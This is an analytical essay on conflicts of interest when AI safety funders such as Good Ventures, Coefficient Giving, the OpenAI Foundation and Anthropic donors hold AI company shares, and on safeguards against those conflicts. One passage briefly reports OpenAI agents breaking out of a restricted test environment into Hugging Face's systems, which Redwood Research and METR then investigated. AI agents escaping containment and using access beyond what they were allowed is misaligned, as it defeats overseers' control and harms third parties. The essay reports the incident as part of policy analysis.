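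Suppose that owning the share makes the foundation's grants less effective in a boom. Regulators might distrust research funded by a part-owner of the industry, or the foundation might avoid the campaigns that would hurt the industry most. If boom-time grants lose about 26% of their effect, the 5.4 units fall to 4.0, the average falls to 2.2, and the advantage disappears. With any larger loss, the diversified fund is better. Nobody has measured this loss for a real foundation.

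The example also favours the industry share by assuming that the last dollar granted in a boom does as much good as the first. If, in a boom, every dollar beyond the first 1.1 did half as much good, the industry share would average about 2.4 units, and a loss of just 8% would be enough to make the fund the better choice.

The case for hedging depends even more on whether grants do more good in a boom. Roth Tran gives the example of an advertising campaign that persuades a fixed percentage of smokers to quit, which helps more people when there are more smokers. But a booming industry can also spend more on lobbying, which could make opposing grants less effective per dollar. If a dollar did one unit of good in a boom and three in a bust, the industry share would average only 1.5 units, while the fund would still average 2.2. A foundation also has to be able to sell its shares and spend the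 money before the harm is done.

The share price must also rise and fall with the harm. Philip Morris's shares could rise because smokers were switching to its smoke-free devices, which would make an anti-smoking foundation richer just as its work became less urgent. The example assumes that buying the shares doesn't help the company. That seems safe for a small stake in a large company, because selling shares has little effect on the cost of capital.

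Roth Tran called hedging "a specific strategy for specific foundations" in *Mission insurance* (American Economic Association, 2019) and said she was not arguing against divestment in general. Universities, for example, have broad purposes that don't depend on oil prices, so she thinks divesting could still be right for them. That is close to the opposite of Schanzenbach and Sitkoff's advice. She also expects hedging to be less useful for a foundation with several missions.

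### What the shares do to the foundation

In a footnote, Roth Tran addresses the main danger of hedging, which is that staff might not fight a company as hard if they know that the endowment paying their salaries depends on its shares. Her model leaves this out. It treats booms and busts as events the foundation doesn't influence and assumes that the foundation then spends all its money on its mission, whereas a foundation that campaigns for new laws is trying to cause the bust.

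A foundation with $200 million, half of it in a company worth $500 billion, would own 0.02% of the company, the same fraction Engine No. 1 had of ExxonMobil. Selling would barely change the company's cost of capital, and the foundation's votes would have little effect unless BlackRock and Vanguard agreed with it. But if the foundation won a reform that cut the company's value by a tenth, it would lose $10 million, a year of grants at a 5% payout. Some AI safety funders have far more than half of their wealth in AI companies.

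For a foundation with a single purpose and trustees who would happily shrink or close it, a defender of hedging could rightly reply that the $10 million matters less once the reform has passed. But most foundations have other programmes, and a children's hospital that relies on the same endowment needs its grant whether or not the reform succeeds. Staff can also lose their jobs in a bust, even if the mission is going well.

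A foundation that hedges also can't fully separate its investments from its grantmaking, because it has to choose its shares with its grants in mind. It could still keep the holdings secret from grant staff, though not from the trustees who approved the strategy.

There is no good evidence on how often foundations spare companies whose shares they hold, but the incentive to do so is much larger than any effect most foundations could have on a company by selling. A foundation that isn't deliberately hedging can remove most of that incentive by moving its money into a diversified fund, and it can keep a few shares if it wants to vote.

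## How AI safety funders are tied to AI companies

Some of the biggest funders of AI safety (work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm) have much larger stakes in AI companies than they would need to vote at a shareholder meeting. The couple behind Coefficient Giving, the largest of these funders, invested in Anthropic in 2021, the year it was founded. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI. Anthropic's founders and employees have promised to give away shares worth well over $100 billion, and some of that money will probably go to groups that examine Anthropic. The Anthropic shares that the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network bought in 2024 are small by comparison.

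### Good Ventures and the Anthropic stake

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away their fortune mainly through a private foundation called Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises them on where to give. Pollard reports that Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. Much of this went to global health, but according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, AI safety had received more than $580 million by about the time of the name change.

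Coefficient now advises other donors too. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, that more than $200 million of its 2025 giving came from people other than her and Moskovitz. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in an interview that it had spent about a tenth as much as the Gates Foundation that year (Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Other donors therefore probably supplied roughly a fifth of the total, and the couple most of the rest.

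The couple's money has gone to both OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2017 they gave a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a little-known non-profit laboratory, and received no shares. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) put that stake at $500 million and reported that the couple had moved it into a non-profit vehicle, which would reinvest the returns. A spokesperson told The New York Times that they did this to avoid profiting personally, but did not name the non-profit.

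The $500 million figure comes from the press, and public tax data do not confirm it. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary of the foundation's tax returns, shows assets of $7.94 billion and charitable spending of $377 million in the year to June 2024. The summary gives totals, not individual holdings, and the couple transferred the stake after that year ended. They may also have transferred it to a non-profit other than Good Ventures.

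The stake has probably grown a great deal. Anthropic's value rose steeply in 2025 and roughly quadrupled between February and November 2026, so the shares would be worth several billion dollars if the non-profit has kept them. At $500 million, the stake would have been only about 6% of Good Ventures' 2024 assets. If it is now worth $5 billion and the couple's other charitable assets haven't changed, it makes up nearly 40% of the total.

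Since the couple gave away their Anthropic shares, they no longer benefit personally when the share price rises, but a higher price still means more money for grants. Any shares in Facebook's parent company, Meta, that remain from the original fortune are a further tie, since Meta also develops AI.

### The OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI

OpenAI started as a non-profit and later set up a company to raise money from investors. For years the non-profit was entitled to whatever profits were left after investors had received a capped return, a claim that was hard to value. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the company. By the end of the year its interests in OpenAI were worth $167 billion, nearly twice the value of the Gates Foundation Trust's investments.

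Like the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the OpenAI Foundation controls a company while owning only about a quarter of its shares. It appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so in principle it could replace the whole board if OpenAI behaved recklessly.

To replace the company's board, the OpenAI Foundation would in practice have to replace most of its own directors. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The exception, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, attends the company's board meetings as an observer. By Hansmann and Thomsen's measure, the foundation has very little managerial distance from the company. Even the Novo Nordisk Foundation had more before its chair also became chair of Novo Nordisk's board.

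The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring because the non-profit's assets belong to charity. In a memorandum of understanding with California, OpenAI agreed that the company's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' gains, when deciding on safety and security. A foundation committee that Kolter chairs can order the company to hold back a model. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general of major changes to its governance.

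These are stronger safeguards than most industrial foundations have. Danish regulators can order a foundation to distribute money, but they have no comparable promise about a company's products to enforce. The memorandum also protects directors if shareholders complain that caution costs them money.

But the foundation itself would bear a large part of that cost. If holding back a model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the foundation would lose nearly $17 billion, or about 400 times what it gave away in 2025. Under the agreement, the directors are supposed to ignore that loss, but an outsider who saw them approve a risky model would have trouble telling whether they had.

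The foundation made $41 million of grants in 2025, about 0.02% of the value of its OpenAI interests at the end of the year. As a public charity, it is exempt from the 5% rule. If the rule had applied, it would have required about $1.4 billion, at the year-end value, for the roughly two months the foundation had held its new shares, and more than $8 billion for a full year.

The figures for 2026 will be a better test. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that the foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year. That is a large increase, but only 0.6% of the stake's value at the end of 2025, or about half the Novo Nordisk Foundation's rate. Only part of the money will go to AI safety. The foundation also funds medical research, and Berger described "AI resilience" (helping society withstand the harms of AI) as one of its big areas.

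### What Anthropic's founders and employees have promised

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026, at $83 each. Three promises to charity depend on those shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the terms, using the company's filings and estimates from TechCrunch. The table shows the value of all three promises at the offering price.

| Promise | Value at $83 a share | When the money could move |
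|---|---|---|
| The seven founders will give away 80% of their equity | $112 billion | Partly from spring 2027, the rest by late 2027 |
| Employees have pledged shares, and Anthropic adds more to match them | About $66 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic has put 5% of its shares in a Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion | No timetable announced |

Together the three promises are worth about $248 billion, so each $1 change in the share price changes their value by about $3 billion. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $87.64 two trading days later. That fall reduced the promises' value by more than $28 billion, more than three times what the Gates Foundation plans to spend in a year.

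The founders' pledge is the largest and the least certain. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so the founders can legally change their minds, and they haven't decided who will receive the money or when. The pledge's value also grew quickly, though nobody promised a larger percentage. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated it at $37.8 billion. By October it was worth nearly $80 billion at the latest private share price, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026).

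Anthropic's founders can give away most of their wealth without giving up control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a company belonging to the seven founders holds a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally but no right to profits. A separate trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. A foundation given billions of dollars in Anthropic stock would therefore depend on the company's success but have very little say in how it behaves. The OpenAI Foundation is in nearly the opposite position.

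About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its programme for donating shares. The company matches pledges from longer-serving employees three to one and pledges from newer staff one to one. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion at a price of $95 a share, and that Anthropic would add about $53 billion. Many employees will use donor-advised funds, which have no annual payout requirement, so charities may wait years for some of the money.

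The Public Benefit Fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not an independent foundation, though Anthropic has promised to publish more about how it will be run. Anthropic's board may give the fund another 2% of the company for every 50% the share price rises above a set price. TechCrunch reported that this is the $83 offering price, which would put the first addition at $124.50. A charity hoping for a grant from the fund would have two reasons to want a higher share price, since the fund's existing shares would be worth more and the fund could receive additional shares.

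American tax law encourages donors to give shares directly instead of selling them and donating the cash. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* explains that donors can deduct the shares' full market value from their income and never pay tax on the gain. Some members of Congress object to the lost revenue. The rule makes charities likely to receive AI stock, and they will then have to decide whether to keep it. A charity that sells the shares on the day it receives them no longer has a stake in their price, but it may still want the donor to give again.

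### What the money pays for

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a restricted test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR is a non-profit that tests how capable and dangerous AI agents are, and Redwood studies how to keep control of AI systems that might be working against their users. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

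Redwood had received $36,566,000 from Coefficient eight months earlier. Berger said that this kind of organisation clearly would not exist without philanthropy. He argued that governments move too slowly to build such expertise, and that AI companies should not be left to regulate themselves. The United States and Britain have government AI safety institutes, but he said they have struggled to keep their staff.

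The grant gave OpenAI no financial leverage over Redwood's investigators. Coefficient's largest donors, however, have a link to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. If that link had any effect, it would more likely have encouraged Redwood to be harsh on OpenAI than lenient, though there is no sign that it did either. But the case provides little evidence about how freely a Coefficient grantee could investigate a similar accident at Anthropic.

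Many smaller groups rely on the same donors. Kindora's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a profile in a fundraising database that draws on the foundation's tax returns, lists recent grants of $3 million to the ARC Research Institute, $2.5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI and about $2.5 million to a Berkeley centre that works on making AI compatible with human interests. It also lists about $4.6 million for MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers. The grants to ARC and the Centre for the Governance of AI were for "general support", which pays for salaries and rent and is usually the hardest money to replace.

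Coefficient admitted in October 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, that its "concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety was a problem, and it asked other funders to correct its blind spots.

TNW expects the dependence to become more dangerous soon. It argues that funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to rely on their share prices, so a crash would cut that funding just when people needed scrutiny most. This is a reasonable worry about the next few years, but it applies less to the money already spent, since Coefficient's grants have come overwhelmingly from a Facebook fortune. A crash might also happen because AI turned out to be less capable than investors had expected, in which case the need for scrutiny might fall along with the budget.

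### Who accepts money from AI companies

In February 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its safety policy. According to Transformer, the policy recommends that AI companies ask independent bodies to review their safety claims, and requires that these bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, then pointed out that many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as AI safety researchers and could become major donors to the organisations that might do the reviews.

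Those organisations have very different rules about such donations, and METR's are among the strictest. It says it has never accepted funding from an AI company. In March it told Transformer that it also refused money from AI company executives and from people it worked with directly on major decisions about risk. Under those rules, a junior engineer at Anthropic with $5 million in shares could apparently still have donated. METR added that it was stricter in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality.

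The rule on METR's website now bars all donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Frontier AI companies are those that develop the most capable models. An engineer at one of them cannot donate to METR, either directly or by recommending a grant from a donor-advised fund. The change may have made little difference to METR's income if METR was already this strict in practice. But because the rule is published, outsiders can now check donations against it.

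METR's new rule still has gaps, since it does not mention former employees or investors who never worked for a company. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, for recommending grants to it. Tallinn, a Skype co-founder, led Anthropic's first big funding round. METR also receives money from pooled funds, whose donors may own AI shares. Excluding everyone with such a connection would be very hard, because many of the people worried enough about AI to fund safety work also invested in companies that promised to build it carefully.

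METR accepts a great deal of free use of AI models from the companies it studies. It needs access to the models to test them, but a company could withdraw that access, just as gambling companies could stop sharing data with researchers they disliked. METR says it discloses in its reports any conflict of interest it cannot avoid.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism has a similar policy. It refuses corporate contributions from organisations directly involved in developing frontier AI, and currently refuses personal donations from their employees. Tarbell publishes Transformer, whose article is the source for most of these comparisons. The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. A publication can therefore refuse donations from Anthropic's staff and still rely on a funder whose biggest donors put money into Anthropic.

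Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, accepts money from large AI companies. Three other well-known safety groups, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had no published policy in March on donations from the companies' employees. They may not take such money, but without a rule their boards will have to decide case by case, and an offer could be larger than the group's annual budget.

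In 2024, AI Now received a grant from the Omidyar Network Fund, whose sister organisation had bought Anthropic shares. Rules about AI companies and their employees would not have covered this grant. A rule would have to cover what donors own as well as where they work.

### Do these funders spare Anthropic, or spread alarm?

PauseAI US campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Holly Elmore, who runs it, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Others expect Anthropic's employees to give in the same way. Transformer predicted that PauseAI, MIRI and a group called Evitable would receive little of their money, while groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible would be well funded. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing AI companies down, and his critics think he believes this because he works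 at one.

Elmore may be right about her own application, but a refusal is weak evidence of favouritism, because Coefficient could sincerely think that a campaign for a pause is unlikely to succeed or would do harm. The prediction about employees is easier to believe, and it could come true without anyone being dishonest. Most Anthropic employees think that building advanced AI carefully is a good idea, and people tend to donate to groups that share their views. This would be an agenda effect, and a large one if the pledges turn into billions of dollars of grants.

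The opposite accusation is that these funders pay people to exaggerate the dangers of AI. In a social media post calling for a congressional investigation, Bass (2026) claimed that money from Anthropic's shares funds both alarming journalism, through Tarbell, and evaluators who offer a solution, such as METR. He argued that Anthropic benefits because frightened politicians will pass regulations that favour it, and that METR cannot risk criticising Anthropic because its funders would lose their money.

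Parts of this criticism are wrong. Bass wrote that METR is on Anthropic's payroll, but METR takes no money from AI companies. Its website lists more than a dozen funders and does not include Good Ventures or Coefficient, although the list is incomplete. Moskovitz and Tuna were also funding work on the dangers of AI several years before Anthropic existed, so they cannot have started in order to raise its share price.

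His broader point about incentives is harder to dismiss. A funder whose wealth grows with Anthropic's can spend more on warnings about AI as Anthropic gets bigger. That wealth could also increase if the government adopts rules that Anthropic can meet more easily than its competitors can. Anthropic itself is a more direct example than METR. This year it has given $40 million to Public First Action, a political group that argues for AI safeguards. Anthropic may sincerely want those safeguards, but it is paying for lobbying on how the government should regulate its own industry.

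The two accusations are compatible, since a funder could pay for general warnings about AI while avoiding any campaign against Anthropic in particular. Lately, though, some of the loudest warnings have been about Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who now helps run a group that sets AI safety standards, said that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. So financial ties have not kept people in AI safety from attacking the company. It would be more informative to know whether any of the harshest critics depend on grants from Coefficient, and whether it renews them.

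When Smith asked about the impression that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger replied that it was "definitely not". He said he did not think Coefficient had the same personal stakes as others in the disputes between Anthropic and OpenAI. He also pointed out that Coefficient shares notes with the OpenAI Foundation and funds many of the same subjects.

Berger is right that Coefficient is a separate organisation with a longer history than Anthropic. It spends far more on malaria and other health problems than a front for an AI company would have reason to. Moving the Anthropic shares into a non-profit also supports what he said about personal stakes, at least for Moskovitz and Tuna. It does less to answer the charge of an institutional conflict, because the shares may still pay for future grants. There are also personal connections, since Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy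 and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Coefficient also has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic's staff that is unrelated to the shares it may benefit from. Its website invites gifts from donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year, and thousands of Anthropic employees may soon be able to afford that. Coefficient has asked other funders to correct its blind spots. If many of these employees give through it, Coefficient will have more donors, but even more of the field's money will pass through one organisation.

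## Which lessons carry over to AI safety funding

Because so much AI safety money passes through a few organisations, a group that turns some of it down may struggle to replace it. The public health schools that refused money from the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World had other funders. Each of the earlier approaches depended on conditions like this, and only some of them hold for AI.

### Refusing the money

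Tobacco companies had a long record of deceit and a product with no safe use, and most researchers who refused their money could find other funders.

AI companies have a shorter and much less damning record than cigarette makers, who spent decades paying for misleading science about a deadly product. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new safety team, then disbanded the team less than a year later, as ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) recounts. During its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI also subpoenaed non-profits that had criticised its restructuring, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that it wanted their internal messages about organising and funding. These actions are good reason for suspicion.

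Proof of the cigarette makers' intentions came only from lawsuits, so the lack of similar proof about AI companies is weak evidence that they are honest. A group that waits for such proof before refusing AI companies' money could wait a very long time.

AI also differs from tobacco in that most uses of it are harmless or helpful, and a catastrophe would hurt AI companies along with everyone else. The companies' interests diverge from the public's mainly over speed and restrictions, because a finding that a model is too dangerous to release costs the company money even if the finding is correct. The case for refusing industry money is therefore much stronger for an evaluator that makes such findings than for a laboratory trying to make models more reliable.

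Gifts from Anthropic employees will depend on thousands of separate decisions, whereas Philip Morris alone decided how much its foundation received. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026), who used to run the business side of the news organisation ProPublica, warns newsrooms that OpenAI has given them $25 million in cash but could stop at any time, as Facebook and Google did. He is far less worried about individuals made rich by AI, since there will be many of them with varying motives.

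AVERI, a new institute that campaigns for outside audits of AI models, also treats donations from AI companies' employees differently from donations from the companies. It accepts free use of the companies' models but no cash from them, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). But its first $7.5 million included gifts from the companies' employees. Miles Brundage, who launched AVERI and used to lead policy research at OpenAI, told The Decoder that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability.

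Brundage may be right about those donors, but employees with different motives can still own shares in the same company. If an evaluator's report halved Anthropic's share price, all the company's employees would have less to give, even if none wanted to punish the evaluator. METR therefore has good reason to refuse employees' money, since it tests particular companies' models. AVERI has less reason while it mainly argues for audits in general, but it would need a stricter rule if it began to judge individual companies.

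### Separating investments from grants

The Gates Foundation's separation policy can work for a programme officer because each company is a small part of a large endowment. Staff who make AI grants with Moskovitz and Tuna's money will find it hard to forget about Anthropic because journalists keep asking about the connection.

If the couple's Anthropic stake is now worth $5 billion, it could make up nearly 40% of their charitable assets. If the share price then fell by a quarter, those assets would shrink by about a tenth, and grant staff would hear about it no matter who managed the investments. The OpenAI Foundation has an even bigger problem, because almost all of its wealth is in the company it oversees.

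Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules don't solve this either. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* covers how staff disclose and resolve conflicts, including when they investigate and recommend grants. Such rules help when one person has a tie that her colleagues lack, but they help much less when the money for everyone's grants comes from the same shares. A funder in this position would have to sell most of those shares before separation could do much good.

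### Controlling the company

The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power to make a company safer than any other AI safety funder. The Novo Nordisk Foundation also controls a company, Novo Nordisk, and the two now share a chair, so the foundation's board is not fully independent, although critics told the Chronicle that it was. The foundation treats the shared chair as a temporary breach of its own principles. OpenAI, by contrast, deliberately put seven of its foundation's eight directors on the company's board to avoid what it called "fragmented governance".

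Copying Danish law would not fix this, because that law requires some directors to be independent of the founder's family but not of the company. The OpenAI Foundation might already meet that requirement.

California set a better example in the 1990s, when it let non-profit health insurers become for-profit companies only after their charitable assets had been preserved for the public. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation pointed out that this created bodies, such as the California Endowment, that the insurers did not govern. These bodies did not control the insurers either. The OpenAI Foundation could control OpenAI and still be independent of it if most of the foundation's board members did not also sit on the company's board.

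*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) compares OpenAI with Hershey. The Hershey trustees have a duty to keep money flowing to a school, so they want much the same thing as other shareholders. The OpenAI Foundation has a duty to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, benefits all of humanity, which may mean giving up profit. Fried and Reiter present this duty as bad news for investors, but it is an advantage for someone who wants safer AI.

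The Hershey case gives less reason to rely on outside supervision. Pennsylvania's attorney general stopped the 2002 sale of the company mainly to protect the town rather than the school. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could intervene if the OpenAI Foundation neglects its mission, but Fried and Reiter doubt that they would have the will, the means or the political clout.

Their main criticism is of arrangements that let people who answer only to themselves override investors for the sake of a company's mission. They call these people "self-appointed mission guardians" and know of only three companies that have had them: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They think the risk is greatest when investors cannot remove the guardians, which was the case at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.)

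When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold their Unilever securities in response. In 2022, against the board's wishes, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel permanently.

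Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. Its non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, apparently in part over safety. According to Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law*, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board gave in and reinstated him. All but one of the original directors left, and several prominent safety researchers later departed.

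Two failures cannot show how often such boards fail, and the Ben & Jerry's board lasted two decades before its public fight with Unilever. A safety funder also need not count investors' losses as a failure if the company becomes safer. But the OpenAI case is a serious warning that legal power may not give a board control. The directors could legally dismiss Altman, but the staff could leave, and many of them stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. A foundation that wants to slow its company down needs support from the people who work there, or at least a plan for what to do if they leave.

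When Fried and Reiter wrote, before Anthropic went public, a large enough majority of its shareholders could end the trust that chooses most of the board. Fried told Gioino that the trustees would probably back off before investors used this power. That makes a disaster like the one at Ben & Jerry's less likely, but it also means the trustees may back off when safety requires them to hold firm.

### Selling the stake early

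The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation removed most of its financial interest in Vertex's prices by selling its royalties. Funders who hold shares in AI companies can similarly remove most of their financial interest by selling them, and once a company is public, its shares are much easier to sell than a royalty.

A funder has to sell nearly all of its stake. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation kept a claim to income from high drug sales for six years after its first deal, and a funder that sells half of a $5 billion stake still has $2.5 billion invested in one company. The conflict of interest also lasts until the funder sells, so selling early matters more than getting a good price.

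The OpenAI Foundation could sell most of its stake without losing control. Under the company's charter, it keeps a majority of the votes in director elections as long as it owns one share of a special class. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, wants the foundation to diversify because its assets could shrink if the AI boom ends.

Diversifying would also reduce the conflict of interest. If the foundation had sold nine-tenths of its stake at the end of 2025, a safety decision that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would have cost the foundation about $1.7 billion instead of nearly $17 billion. It would then have had many votes and relatively little to lose, which is the favourable position in Broccardo and colleagues' model.

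OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, argues that a large stake is useful because the foundation will have more to give away as the company succeeds. This is true, but the stake also gives the directors a reason to approve a risky product. Selling a stake this large would take years and might lower the share price. A funder that wants more money if AI booms, which is the aim of mission hedging, could instead buy shares in a range of companies that would benefit, and avoid those its grantees examine.

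### Opposing the industry while still rich from it

The Rockefeller Family Fund asked for an investigation of ExxonMobil before selling its shares, so a funder can oppose an industry without leaving it first. But fossil fuels made up only about 6% of the fund's investments. Omidyar paid for a campaign against monopolies while he still had a large stake in eBay, but the campaign's main targets were other companies. Neither case shows a funder attacking the company that supplies most of its wealth, as Anthropic's founders would if they paid for a campaign to restrict Anthropic.

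Anthropic supports some regulation of itself. When it explained its gifts to Public First Action, it wrote that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims and penalise unsafe practices. This goes further than most companies would, but Anthropic is choosing which restrictions to promote. Bella DeVaan, who studies the giving of very rich people, objects to this kind of choice and thinks the public should decide what AI companies owe society (Gamboa 2026, *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*).

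Grant recipients can sometimes oppose the company that funds them. PICO California, a network of community groups, received $450,000 from OpenAI and planned to stay in the Eyes on OpenAI coalition. Its director said the grant put no limits on advocacy beyond the usual ones for charities. This is encouraging, but it is only one grant. A better test would be whether OpenAI offers another. OpenAI's subpoenas to other members of the coalition may have made some critics more cautious.

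### A levy on AI companies

New York has already passed something like a levy. From January 2027, AI developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million must share the running costs of a new state office that oversees them, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state sets the charge, collects it and spends it. But the money pays for the regulator, not for outside researchers. President Trump has also ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome.

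Several politicians have proposed larger charges for other purposes. Senator Bernie Sanders wants AI companies to pay a tax in shares. A seven-person commission would hold the shares, pay Americans a dividend and use the votes they carry to block harmful decisions (TNW, 2026). Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax companies on their revenue or on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, to pay for jobs if AI causes mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would use taxes on large AI companies to pay for apprenticeships, support for displaced workers and infrastructure (Reason Foundation, *Democrats pivot on AI*).

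These plans would mostly share AI's profits or protect workers. Sanders's commission would have some power over safety, but it would also make the government part-owner of the companies it regulates. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity* quotes a critic, DeHaven, who thinks a government with such a stake could not regulate neutrally. A cash levy would create a weaker version of the same conflict, as Britain's gambling taxes do.

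The proposal closest to Britain's levy is voluntary. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. That would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, so one large company's contribution could cover the grant that Coefficient gave Redwood. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none became too close to one company.

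This would remove a company's power to choose a friendly assessor, but the company could still stop paying. British gambling companies also gave money to a separate charity, and the government still decided it needed a compulsory levy. A legislature could keep the money coming by setting the levy's rate in law, having a regulator collect it, and guaranteeing a share for research. Choosing who spends the money would be harder. Berger says the American and British AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and a government that wants faster AI development might appoint people who share that view.

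ARI prefers a tax incentive for companies' own safety and security research. The incentive could fund useful work, but the companies would still choose the research questions.

### Do the analogies mislead?

Unlike tobacco executives, many AI safety donors were worried about the dangers of their industry before it made them rich. Open Philanthropy, for example, was funding AI safety work before Anthropic existed. People who have worried about a danger for years seem less likely to abandon that concern for money.

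This is a good reply to the charge that these donors are only pretending to care, but a weaker one to the charge of a conflict of interest. The parents who started the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation cared about their children, and their charity still earned more when a drug cost more. People who joined Anthropic out of worry may be sincerely unwilling to fund someone who thinks no company should build advanced AI. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who expects Anthropic's staff mostly to keep their pledges, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks.

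Another objection is that safety researchers need the companies more than tobacco researchers did. A scientist can buy cigarettes in a shop, but nobody outside OpenAI can examine one of its unreleased models or internal accidents without the company's help. Redwood and METR could investigate the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI let them work in its offices. If safety researchers treated AI companies as the tobacco field treats cigarette makers, they would lose much of their evidence.

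But evaluators can use a company's models for free and still refuse its money, as METR and AVERI do. Access can still give a company influence, so Koivula and Tlaie want penalties for companies that retaliate and a protected channel for reporting interference. New York's law requires large developers to explain how they use outside evaluators, which makes it easier to see who has access but does not guarantee access to anyone. Evaluators would depend on the companies for access whether or not they took their money.

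The most serious objection to refusing the money is that the field could go unfunded. Yach made the same argument about harm reduction, and for researchers in poor countries he had a point. Governments spend little on outside scrutiny of AI, and the promised Anthropic money is many times more than anything the field has had. If the strictest groups refuse it, less careful groups could take it and come to dominate the field.

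This is a good reason not to ask everyone to refuse. A programme that trains researchers can accept money that an evaluator should turn down. Evaluators also need far less money than the donors have. A $1 billion fund paying out 5% a year could give $50 million annually, and it would be less than half of 1% of what Anthropic, its founders and its employees have promised. If the gift were irrevocable, the fund sold the shares at once and independent trustees ran it, evaluators could use the money without depending on the share price or on another gift. METR's current rule might still exclude such a fund, because AI company employees would have funded it.

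### What each safeguard would fix

Suppose a funder owns $5 billion of Anthropic shares and gives an evaluator $10 million a year. If the evaluator publishes a critical report and the share price falls by 2%, the funder loses $100 million, ten times its annual grant. If the funder had already sold nine-tenths of its shares, it would lose $10 million. If it had instead paid three years of grants in advance, it would still lose $100 million, but it could not take that money back from the evaluator. Having an employee who owned Anthropic stock stay out of the grant decision would not change the funder's loss.

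The table compares the main safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it would fix | Main cost or weakness | Who has adopted or proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding pledges | Donors could not take back the money if a grantee angered them | Donors could still choose friendlier grantees | Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit; the founders' pledges are still revocable |
| Scheduled diversification | The funder would have little interest in one company's share price | The funder gives up later gains | Eyes on OpenAI wants the OpenAI Foundation to diversify |
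| Grant committees without shareholders | Nobody choosing grants would gain personally from a higher share price | Many knowledgeable people could not serve | RAND used reviewers without financial stakes for a research agenda, though not for grants |
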